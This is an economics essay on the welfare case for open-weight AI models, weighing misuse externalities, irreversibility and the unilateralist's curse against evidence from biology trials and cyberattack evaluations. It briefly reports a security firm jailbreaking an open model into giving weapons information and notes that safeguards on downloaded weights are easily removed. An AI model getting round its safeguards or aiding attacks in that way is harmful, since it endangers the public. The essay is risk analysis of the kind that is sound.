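# Misuse externalities and the limits of the welfare case for free access to AI models

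## Why would economists give a trained model away?

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a developer produces through a long and expensive run of training on data. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. Developers offer the public access in two main ways. Some release the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. These open-weight models include Meta's Llama series and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Other developers keep the weights on servers and answer users' requests from there, usually for a fee. This is called hosted access, and it lets the provider monitor use, limit it or end it. Most models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed models, meaning the public can use them only through hosted access.

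Welfare economics compares arrangements by adding up everyone's gains and losses. When one more person can use a good without leaving less for others, the standard recommendation is to let everyone have it for what it costs to supply, which for a computer file is close to nothing. But some people use AI models to commit fraud or break into computers, and nobody can recall a file once it has been released. Whether the recommendation still holds in that case depends on the reasoning behind it, which economists developed decades before anyone trained a large language model.

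### From toll bridges to software

The marginal cost of a good is the cost of supplying one more unit of it. Hotelling (1938, reprinted 1990), in *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation*, argued that general welfare is greatest when everything sells at marginal cost, an idea he traced to the French engineer Jules Dupuit. He objected to bridge tolls, for example, because a finished bridge carries an extra car at almost no cost. If the toll is a dollar and the crossing is worth fifty cents to a driver, she stays at home, and fifty cents of benefit is lost without making anybody else better off. Economists call this a deadweight loss. Someone must still pay for the bridge, and Hotelling wanted taxpayers to do so. He proposed using taxes on incomes, inheritances and land to cover the fixed costs of railways, waterworks and power plants too, rejecting the maxim that "every tub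 must stand on its own bottom".

Bridges do jam at rush hour, but in 1954 Paul Samuelson set out the theory for goods that never jam. *Private Good, Externality, Public Good* quotes his definition, in which each person's consumption "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good". Economists now call such goods nonrival. A weather forecast is nonrival, while a sandwich is rival. A nonrival good can still be excludable, meaning that its owner can keep people from using it. If it is not excludable, it is a public good. Samuelson asked how much of such a good a society should make. Since everyone enjoys the same unit, the right amount is where the sum of everyone's valuations of a little more equals the cost of providing it. *Pure and Impure Public Goods* points out that the rule also covers private goods. For a sandwich, everyone except the eater adds zero to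 the sum.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, applied the same reasoning to information. Passing on a piece of knowledge often costs very little, and if it cost nothing, he wrote, the best allocation "would obviously call for unlimited distribution". He also saw that owners have trouble limiting distribution, because any buyer can reproduce the information cheaply and break the seller's monopoly. This hurts the seller, but Arrow counted it an advantage for spreading existing knowledge. Open weights fit his description closely, because a company that downloads a model can host it in competition with the developer that trained it.

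The version that fits software best came from Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which gives computer code as an example of a nonrival good that its owner can still make excludable, by law or by encryption. Romer imagined a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If A is the nonrival input (the design), X is all the rival inputs (buildings, machines, labour) and F(A, X) is output, then F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), so doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output. The same equation describes an AI service if A is the model's weights and X is the chips and electricity, because twice as many chips, with the electricity to run them, can answer twice as many requests using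 the same weights.

### Weights and computing power

The case for a price near zero applies only to the weights. Running the model uses electricity, and a chip working on one person's request has less capacity for everyone else's. Writers on AI sometimes blur this distinction. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, class language models as "quasi-public goods", nonrival but excludable, and describe them as able to serve millions of people at once at near-zero marginal cost. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but serving millions takes data centres, and their own formal model includes a congestion point, past which users get in each other's way. Hotelling's rule therefore sets the price of hosted access equal to the cost of the computing.

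The market for open models gives a rough idea of that cost. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected prices and usage from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to dozens of model providers. Anyone with the hardware can host an open model, and competition among hosts pushes the price down towards marginal cost. Sixteen firms offered DeepSeek-V3, whereas only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. In the summer of 2025, the usage-weighted average price per million tokens (words or pieces of words) was 0.23 dollars for open models and 1.86 dollars for closed ones. Nagle and Yue attribute most of that gap to the lack of competing hosts for closed models, though some of it may reflect higher running costs, which they did not observe.

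### Five users and one price

Suppose five people want to use a model, and access is worth $100, $60, $30, $10 and $5 to them. Supplying each person costs $2, mostly for computing. Surplus is what access is worth to a user minus what it costs to supply, regardless of who ends up with the money.

| Value to the user | Surplus at a price of 2 dollars | Surplus at a price of 50 dollars |
|---|---|---|
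| 100 | 98 | 98 |
| 60 | 58 | 58 |
| 30 | 28 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **195** | **156** |

At a price of 2 dollars, all five buy. At 50 dollars, only two do, and the total falls by 39 dollars, a fifth of what was available. This is the deadweight loss. The two who still buy pay 96 dollars more than it costs to serve them, but the seller receives that money, so the total doesn't change. The loss comes from charging everyone the same price. A seller who knew what access was worth to each person could charge each a little less than that, serve all five and avoid the loss. Free tiers and cheap small models only partly achieve this, because a seller can only guess what access is worth to a stranger.

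Access at marginal cost has a serious drawback, which Arrow stated alongside the case for it. Free distribution makes the best use of information but gives nobody a reason to invest in producing it. A property right restores that reason, but causes underuse exactly to the extent that it works. Romer described the same problem in a firm's accounts, where sales at marginal cost pay for the factory and the workers but leave nothing for the design. Suppose the five-user model cost 90 dollars to train. It is worth making, since its users stand to gain 195. At a price of 50 the developer clears 96 and goes ahead, but at a price of 2 it recovers none of the 90, and all five users go without unless a taxpayer or a patron steps in. Many companies release weights anyway. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, to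 estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of what it costs the owner at the time, so these companies must be counting on later returns. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, has argued that open weights discourage investment in the most advanced models. Stout (2026), who opposes restrictions on open weights, answers in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that Linux replicated much of what Windows does and the profits moved to cloud services and applications. That comparison is less reassuring if, as some allege, open developers train on the outputs of closed models. In that case, according to *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, they are largely relying on work that the closed companies paid for.

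### What users of closed models might save

Nagle and Yue estimated how much money users lose by paying for closed models when open ones would serve. For each week from June to August 2025, and for each closed model in use on OpenRouter, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark (a standard test) and cost less. When they found one, they calculated how much users would have saved if all of the closed model's traffic had moved to it. For example, Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on a set of graduate-level science questions and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 received far more traffic.

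They repeated the exercise with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among the open candidates. The savings ranged from 57 to 80 per cent of all spending on the platform. They applied the median, about 71 per cent, to an estimated market of 35.1 billion dollars to get their preferred figure of 24.8 billion dollars for 2025. Other assumptions about market size and the savings rate gave figures from 20.1 to 48.3 billion dollars.

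This is a bold extrapolation. OpenRouter handles roughly one per cent of the market at most, its customers have chosen a service built for switching between models, and the 35.1 billion is itself a projection from a survey-based estimate for the first half of the year. Nagle and Yue think the bias in their sample makes their figure too low, if anything, because customers elsewhere probably neglect open models even more than these do. That seems a fair argument about the sample.

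A harder problem is that benchmarks don't measure everything users pay for. Someone who pays ten times as much for a model with a lower test score may be badly informed, and Nagle and Yue talked to organisations that believed an open model would expose their data to competitors. But she may just as well be paying for reliability, for a supplier she can hold to account, or to avoid rebuilding her software around a different model. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* describes many of the most impressive advantages of closed models as "totally unmeasured on public benchmarks". The more of these unmeasured advantages there are, the less of the 24.8 billion is a loss. Nagle and Yue accept this and describe their figure as the implicit value of whatever keeps users with closed models, which they do not claim to have identified.

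Openness also doesn't account for all of the saving, since customers could have had some of it by moving to newer and cheaper closed models. Nagle and Yue estimated that if open models vanished, their users would spend only 0.35 to 1.23 billion dollars more. The pattern of neglect also changed quickly. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in the 2025 data. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that by the middle of 2026, Chinese open models alone accounted for more than half of the platform's usage, and that most of that growth had come since March.

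Even a perfect version of this estimate would not measure deadweight loss. Nagle and Yue held usage fixed and multiplied it by a difference in price. In the five-user example, that corresponds to the 96 dollars that two buyers pay above cost, not the 39 dollars lost because the other three never buy. Most of the 24.8 billion would therefore be a transfer from sellers back to buyers, apart from whatever computing the switch saved. People who stayed away because of the price do not appear in OpenRouter's records, so the method cannot measure their loss.

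### The people outside the sale

The calculations so far count only users and sellers. Near the start of his paper, Arrow says that competition leads to the best outcome only if everything that matters to people's welfare is traded on a market, and he lists a gap between private and social cost among the classic reasons this condition fails. Such a gap is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. Arthur Pigou analysed these gaps in *The Economics of Welfare*, and a charge equal to the external harm an activity causes is called a Pigouvian tax after him.

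If a fraudster uses a chatbot to steal a woman's savings, the loss falls on someone who had no part in the chatbot's sale, and neither the fraudster nor the developer pays for it. This harm is a misuse externality, and the marginal-cost argument assumes there is none. In the five-user example, cutting the price from 50 dollars to 2 adds 39 dollars to total welfare before counting any harm. If one of the three people who buy only at the lower price does 40 dollars' worth of damage to a stranger, the cut reduces total welfare by 1 dollar.

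## What changes when a copied model can do harm?

In the five-user example, one buyer who did 40 dollars of damage was enough to make the lower price a mistake. The problem is greater with AI models because the same model can serve every harmful user as well as every honest one.

A model is a nonrival good, like Romer's disk-drive design. If it can help one gang write convincing fraudulent letters, it can help every gang at the same time and equally well. Dynamite is a rival good, because a safe-breaker uses up each stick he sets off. A thousand robberies therefore take a thousand sticks, and somebody has to make and sell each of them.

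Samuelson's sum should also include the people at risk, for whom the model's value can be negative. Suppose a model is worth 4 million dollars to its users, and 10 million other people would each pay 50 cents to remove the extra risk it brings. The sum is minus 1 million dollars, so a hypothetical planner who counts everyone's gains and losses would not supply the model. Those 50 cents do not show up in any market, because a patient cannot buy an exemption from a computer attack on her hospital. Economists call such a risk a public bad, meaning that once somebody supplies it, it affects many people at once and they cannot pay to avoid it. An engineered epidemic would be close to a pure case. Fraud is a mixed case, because each victim loses only her own savings but everyone with a telephone shares the risk.

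### Harm per request and harm per release

When a model runs on its provider's servers, harm grows with use. If one request in 100,000 leads to 5,000 dollars of damage, each request causes an expected 5 cents of harm. The provider can reduce the total by limiting use, or stop it growing by withdrawing the model.

Publishing a model's weights is a single decision, after which the developer can't step in to stop individual misuses. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button", because people can keep copying and sharing the file indefinitely. Users can also remove the safeguards on downloaded weights relatively easily, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

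Dividing the harm among downloads also makes little sense. Someone the developer refuses the thousandth copy can get the file from one of the 999 people who already have it, so the harm depends almost entirely on whether the first copy gets out. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release decisions, reflects this by treating ordinary misuse as a flow over time and adding a separate, one-time cost to any policy that publishes weights.

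### The value of keeping the choice open

The simplest rule for a planner is to release the weights if the expected benefits exceed the expected added harm plus the value of keeping the choice open. Added harm means harm beyond what people could already do with existing tools, and researchers have to measure it case by case. The idea that keeping a choice open has value comes from environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied irreversible decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A government that preserves a forest can still clear it later, but cannot undo the clearing. Similarly, the developer of a hosted model can still publish the weights later.

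Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring 20 million dollars of benefits this year and 20 million next year, beyond what hosted access provides. Misuse would add 10 million dollars of harm this year. There is a 70 per cent chance that the harm stays at 10 million next year and a 30 per cent chance that criminals find a profitable new use for the model and the harm rises to 60 million. The planner will know which by the end of this year.

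Over the two years, the benefits of releasing now come to 40 million. The expected harm is 10 million this year plus 25 million next year (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60), or 35 million in all. Releasing now therefore has an expected net gain of 5 million, but the planner could also wait.

| Plan (millions of dollars, compared with hosting in both years) | Harm stays low (70%) | Harm rises (30%) | Expected gain |
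|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −30 | 5 |
| Host in both years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Host this year, then decide | 10 | 0 | 7 |

A planner who waits gives up this year's net gain of 10 million, but she avoids the bad case by releasing next year only if harm has stayed low. Waiting is worth 7 million on average, compared with 5 million for releasing now.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let G be next year's net gain from having the weights out, which here is either +10 or −40. Then

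option value = E[max(G, 0)] − max(E[G], 0),

where E means the expected value. The first term is what the planner can expect if she learns G before choosing, which is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The second is what she can expect if she must choose without learning it. Since E[G] is −5, she would keep the model hosted and get 0. The option value is therefore 7 million, and the rule gives the same answer as the table: benefits of 40 million do not exceed expected harm of 35 million plus 7 million. If this year's benefits were more than 22 million instead of 20, releasing at once would be the better choice.

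The option value is never negative, because a planner can ignore what they learn. It also doesn't depend on the planner being risk-averse, since the calculation uses plain averages. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain future benefits with their expected value, which leaves out the option value.

The option value of waiting depends on learning something useful. Delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved, as the OECD explains in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis. Information that would not change the decision is also worthless. If the worse outcome in the example were 15 million dollars of harm, the planner would release next year either way, and the option value would be zero. A year of hosting can show what users attempt and how well potential victims cope, but it probably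 reveals less about what people would do with an unmonitored copy.

The term's importance varies widely in practice. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the compensation people wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the cleaner water. The chapter also warns that waiting can itself do irreversible damage, as with global warming. This applies to AI if defenders need a model before attackers get something similar.

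### What kind of hazard is a model?

People worried about dangerous knowledge long before anyone published model weights. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He sorted these hazards into more than two dozen overlapping kinds but did not try to weigh them against the benefits of information.

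Several of Bostrom's types of information hazard fit AI models well. A data hazard comes from specific, detailed information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, so model weights that can supply such details are a data hazard. An idea hazard can arise without details. Showing that an atomic bomb was possible helped others to build one, and a developer that announces what its closed model can do helps rivals in the same way. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a danger that was already public. A safety report that singles out one worrying capability may do this, and so may an attempt at secrecy. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

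He also described an enemy hazard, in which a country's military research leaks and strengthens its opponents. If secrets leak faster the further ahead a country gets, racing ahead may bring it little lasting advantage. The closest match to the misuse externality is what he called an information infrastructure misuse hazard, in which a system works as designed but serves a harmful purpose. He had in mind a government database inherited by a worse government, but the description also fits a chatbot that writes a polished letter for a swindler.

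Other entries concern AI but not misuse. His artificial intelligence hazard is the danger from a very capable program acting on its own, and his development hazard covers the side effects of technical progress in general. Some entries have little bearing on whether to release a model's weights. A spoiler hazard is the risk of learning the score before watching the match, an embarrassment hazard is the risk of awkward facts coming out, and a mindset hazard is the risk that knowledge makes people cynical.

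Bostrom's definition of information hazards doesn't cover all the ways an AI model can help someone do harm. He deliberately excluded false information, which fraud and impersonation depend on. A model can also do work for its user, which a blueprint cannot. His categories therefore describe what a model might teach a criminal better than the work it might do for him.

### The least cautious holder

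The two-year example assumed that one planner controls the model. But several developers may hold models with similar capabilities, and any of them can publish. A developer that waits then keeps the choice open only if the others wait too.

In this situation, restraint by developers is what economists call a weakest-link public good. If each family on an island maintains one stretch of the dike around it, the sea comes in at the lowest point, so the whole island gets only as much protection as the least careful family provides. With most public goods, such as a charity's funds, one person's extra effort can make up for another's neglect, but with a weakest-link good it can't. If nine of ten developers withhold a dangerous capability and the tenth publishes it, the public is about as exposed as if all ten had published it.

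Encouragingly, no family can rely on a neighbour's higher dike to protect it, so each has good reason to do its share as long as it expects the others to do theirs. But that reason disappears once one stretch is down. Similarly, a developer that expects a rival to publish a model gains little safety by withholding its own.

Standards of caution can differ widely between developers. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra safety testing, in which it trained the model to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that the model was no more dangerous than others already available, and released it. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Those companies may also have judged their models safe, but outsiders had no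 way to check.

### Ten well-meaning developers

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such problems arise even without greed or carelessness. Even if everyone involved cares only about the common good, it is enough that people sometimes misjudge and that any one of them can act alone.

Suppose ten developers each hold a model that would do more harm than good if released. Each studies the question separately and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that at least one releases its model. With 20 developers and the same error rate, that chance rises to 64 per cent. In general, if each of N developers errs independently with probability p, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

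The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. The average opinion of ten people may be quite accurate, but whether the model gets out depends on the most optimistic of them. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

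The 40 per cent figure assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release would stay at 5 per cent. Real developers share many methods, so the true figure is probably between the two. But they also have commercial reasons to publish, which would raise the figure and which the calculation leaves out.

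Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence, take a vote or defer to an existing institution. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on guidelines. National laws are a weaker remedy when a model can be copied across borders, because its release then depends on the most permissive country instead of the most optimistic developer.

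### Is the curse as bad as it looks?

A thoughtful enough developer might avoid the curse without talking to anyone. Her decision makes a difference only if none of the other nine releases, and in that case they have probably all judged release to be harmful. She should therefore doubt her own favourable opinion. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* applies this reasoning to scientists deciding whether to publish a risky paper. With 15 scientists whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, one who thinks publication beneficial should go ahead with a probability of only about 15 per cent. By the same formula, a harmful paper is then published about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if each scientist acts on her own impression. That is still a large risk, and the essay finds that a majority vote does far better.

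Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often solve the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because it will go through years of testing and others can stop it. He expects the curse to matter most for new technologies, under-regulated fields and rare disasters, and he put future AI in all three categories. Published weights fit his account of when to worry, because no one can take them back if later testing reveals a problem.

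The most serious objection is that the same reasoning can suppress useful knowledge. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the documents presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among them would have blocked the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the astronomer Galileo and Ignaz Semmelweis, a pioneer of antiseptic practice, and argues that dissenters already face plenty of pressure to conform. On this view, people who want to stop a release should argue that it would cause specific harms, rather than rely on a general suspicion of acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that the right amount of deference depends on how much people in a field already defer to each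 other.

The objection has force because the 40 per cent calculation assumes that release is harmful. Suppose instead that release would be beneficial, but all ten developers must agree to it and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting. Then there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them blocks a useful model. A majority vote makes both errors very unlikely if the developers judge independently, since the chance that six or more of the ten are wrong is about three in a million. The people who bear the risk might reasonably ask for a vote too, because the developers could all agree and still ignore the harm that misuse does to everyone else.

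## How much harm does releasing a model add?

The planner's rule for releasing weights counts only the harm that a release adds, which researchers call its marginal risk. Counting every crime people commit with the model would overstate this harm. For example, a swindler who writes a fraudulent letter with a downloaded model might otherwise have used a hosted chatbot or written it himself.

Suppose n people a year attempt some crime, each succeeds with probability p, and each success does damage D. The expected harm is n × p × D, and a release can raise any of the three. If 100 people try and 10 per cent succeed, there are 10 successful crimes. A model that raises the success rate to 14 per cent adds 4 more. But if easy access also leads another 100 people to try, there will be 28 successful crimes, 18 more than without the release.

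Most of those newcomers would be opportunistic misusers, people with few resources who act mainly because access is easy. A release usually changes less for a sophisticated adversary, such as a foreign intelligence service. If a developer withholds a model, that kind of adversary has the means to find a substitute, such as a rival model or a stolen copy.

### Six steps and two verdicts

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, adapted from threat analysis in computer security. An analyst first names the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources. She describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place, such as spam filters or criminal laws, and only then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. She then considers how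 easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states her assumptions and remaining uncertainties.

How much harm a release adds depends on what it is compared with, which might be a web search, an older open model or hosted access to the same model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted access is safe, because its safeguards fail too.

They worked through two cases, with opposite results.

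| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Turning photographs into sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups and states | People targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools came first |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove images, but the software is everywhere |
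| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Vast numbers of images and several documented incidents |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the models too | Hard, since many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already released will stay in use |
| **Marginal risk in 2024** | **Low** | **Considerable** |

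Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They concluded that none of those six could show an increase in risk by itself, not that the studies were wrong. The gaps help explain why people talk past each other about open models. One researcher shows that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, another replies that the internet does too, and both can be right. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only threats somebody has thought of and doesn't weigh the risk of a release against its benefits.

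### Sexual images of real people

The evidence of added harm is clearest for sexual images made without the subject's consent, even though the abuse is older than the models. By 2020, a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. According to Kapoor and colleagues, open image models then let users train a model further on pictures of one particular person, and once somebody shared the result, people with no editing skill could use it. Hosted image generators, by contrast, can block requests for such images.

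Without these releases, skilled and determined abusers would still have had Photoshop, but people with a grudge and no skill would have had only cruder tools, and many of them would probably have done nothing. The releases therefore seem to have added harm mainly by raising n, the number of people who try. The size of the increase is unknown because Kapoor and colleagues relied on reported incidents and did not count how many images exist only because of the releases. They raise a similar concern that sexual images of children could become too numerous for the police to handle.

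Withholding the next image model would do little to help the victims, because people already have existing models on their laptops. Kapoor and colleagues see more promise in acting against models customised to make the abusive images and against the distribution of those images.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A biological attack could do far more damage, but the evidence on what AI adds is less direct. Most earlier studies tested whether models help people find information or write plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet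 alone. The participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

This design measures marginal risk more directly than most, because the internet-only group shows what novices can do with existing tools. The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

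The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. The people with models also had a higher completion rate in 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that models multiply the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74, which would mean that models reduce the chance of success, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

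The main result is weak evidence that models make no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate is more informative and makes a very large effect on individual tasks unlikely, but the team chose that analysis only after seeing how few people had finished. The trial also did not cover obtaining materials, equipping a laboratory or joining the tasks into one continuous project.

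Another problem is that the trial's models are now dated. Participants began with those available in June 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only in August. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), estimates that open models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months. At that pace, by about April 2026, open models should have caught up with every model used in the trial. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. So anyone can now download a more capable model than the novices had. The trial is still a reasonable guide to what open models of mid-2025 ability could do, because its models ran without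 the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Newer tests of open models in biology have mostly measured the models' answers rather than what people achieve with them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct. Correctness matters because the models in the laboratory trial often gave novices wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A detailed wrong answer looks dangerous in CAISI's test, but following it could waste weeks of a novice's work.

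### Misuse that somebody can see

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported accounts that were misusing its models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The disclosure is evidence that some people attempt such misuse even on a service whose owner can watch them. It doesn't show how much they gained, which depends on what they could have learned from textbooks, web searches or another model.

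Anthropic could find these users because it hosts Claude. Publicly known misuse therefore skews towards hosted models, and a shortage of known incidents involving open models is weak evidence that they are harmless. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers of open models could monitor abuse of comparable hosted services to infer how people are using the downloaded models. Some of the contributors work for Z.ai, which has an interest in showing that it can manage the risks of open release.

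Demonstrations of bad behaviour are a poor substitute for incident data. CBS News also reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week getting round the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, until the model produced dangerous information about weapons and attacks. This establishes a threat, the first of the six steps, but not how much the model adds to what was already in print.

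### How far behind are open models?

Cyberattacks are easier to study than biological attacks because a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, and researchers can build networks for it to attack. A common measure is the lag between open and closed models, which is how long ago the best closed models performed as well as a new open model does now. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this lag for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

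The institute first gave the models 70 short exercises, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The second test was an attack on a simulated company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

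UK AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best even when new.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the Anthropic models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A low price can add harm even when the model is no better than the alternatives, because more people can afford to try and each can try more often.

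These simulations are easier than real attacks because nobody defends the network and setting off an alarm has no consequences. But UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune its set-up to get their best performance.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If that is the true rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to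 break into a system. It gained full control in none of 41 tasks, whereas the leading closed models did so in 20 on average. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason for the weak exploit scores. An American official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced help with hacking, so those outputs would contain few examples of it. If the accusation is true, safeguards on closed models may also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

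### Parity on some tests, a wide gap on others

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after a two-week delay for extra safety testing. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports three comparisons with closed models. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricts because it fears misuse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind closed models overall.

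So GLM-5.3 was nearly level with Mythos at attacking individual flaws but well behind the best closed models at running a long operation. A single figure in months doesn't show that difference. Some of GLM-5.3's successes may also be less impressive than they look. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that in Irregular's tests of finding flaws in public code, the model reconstructed code from memory in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. If a model remembers a flaw, other people probably know about it already, so releasing the model adds less harm.

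Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports on a test that the Israeli company A Security published in November 2026. The company built new web applications for the test, so memory cannot explain the results. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the planted flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent per run, matching or beating five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the cheapest closed model cost $9.54. However, this is a single company's test, which used that company's own software and included no Anthropic models.

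### What will the closed model do for a criminal?

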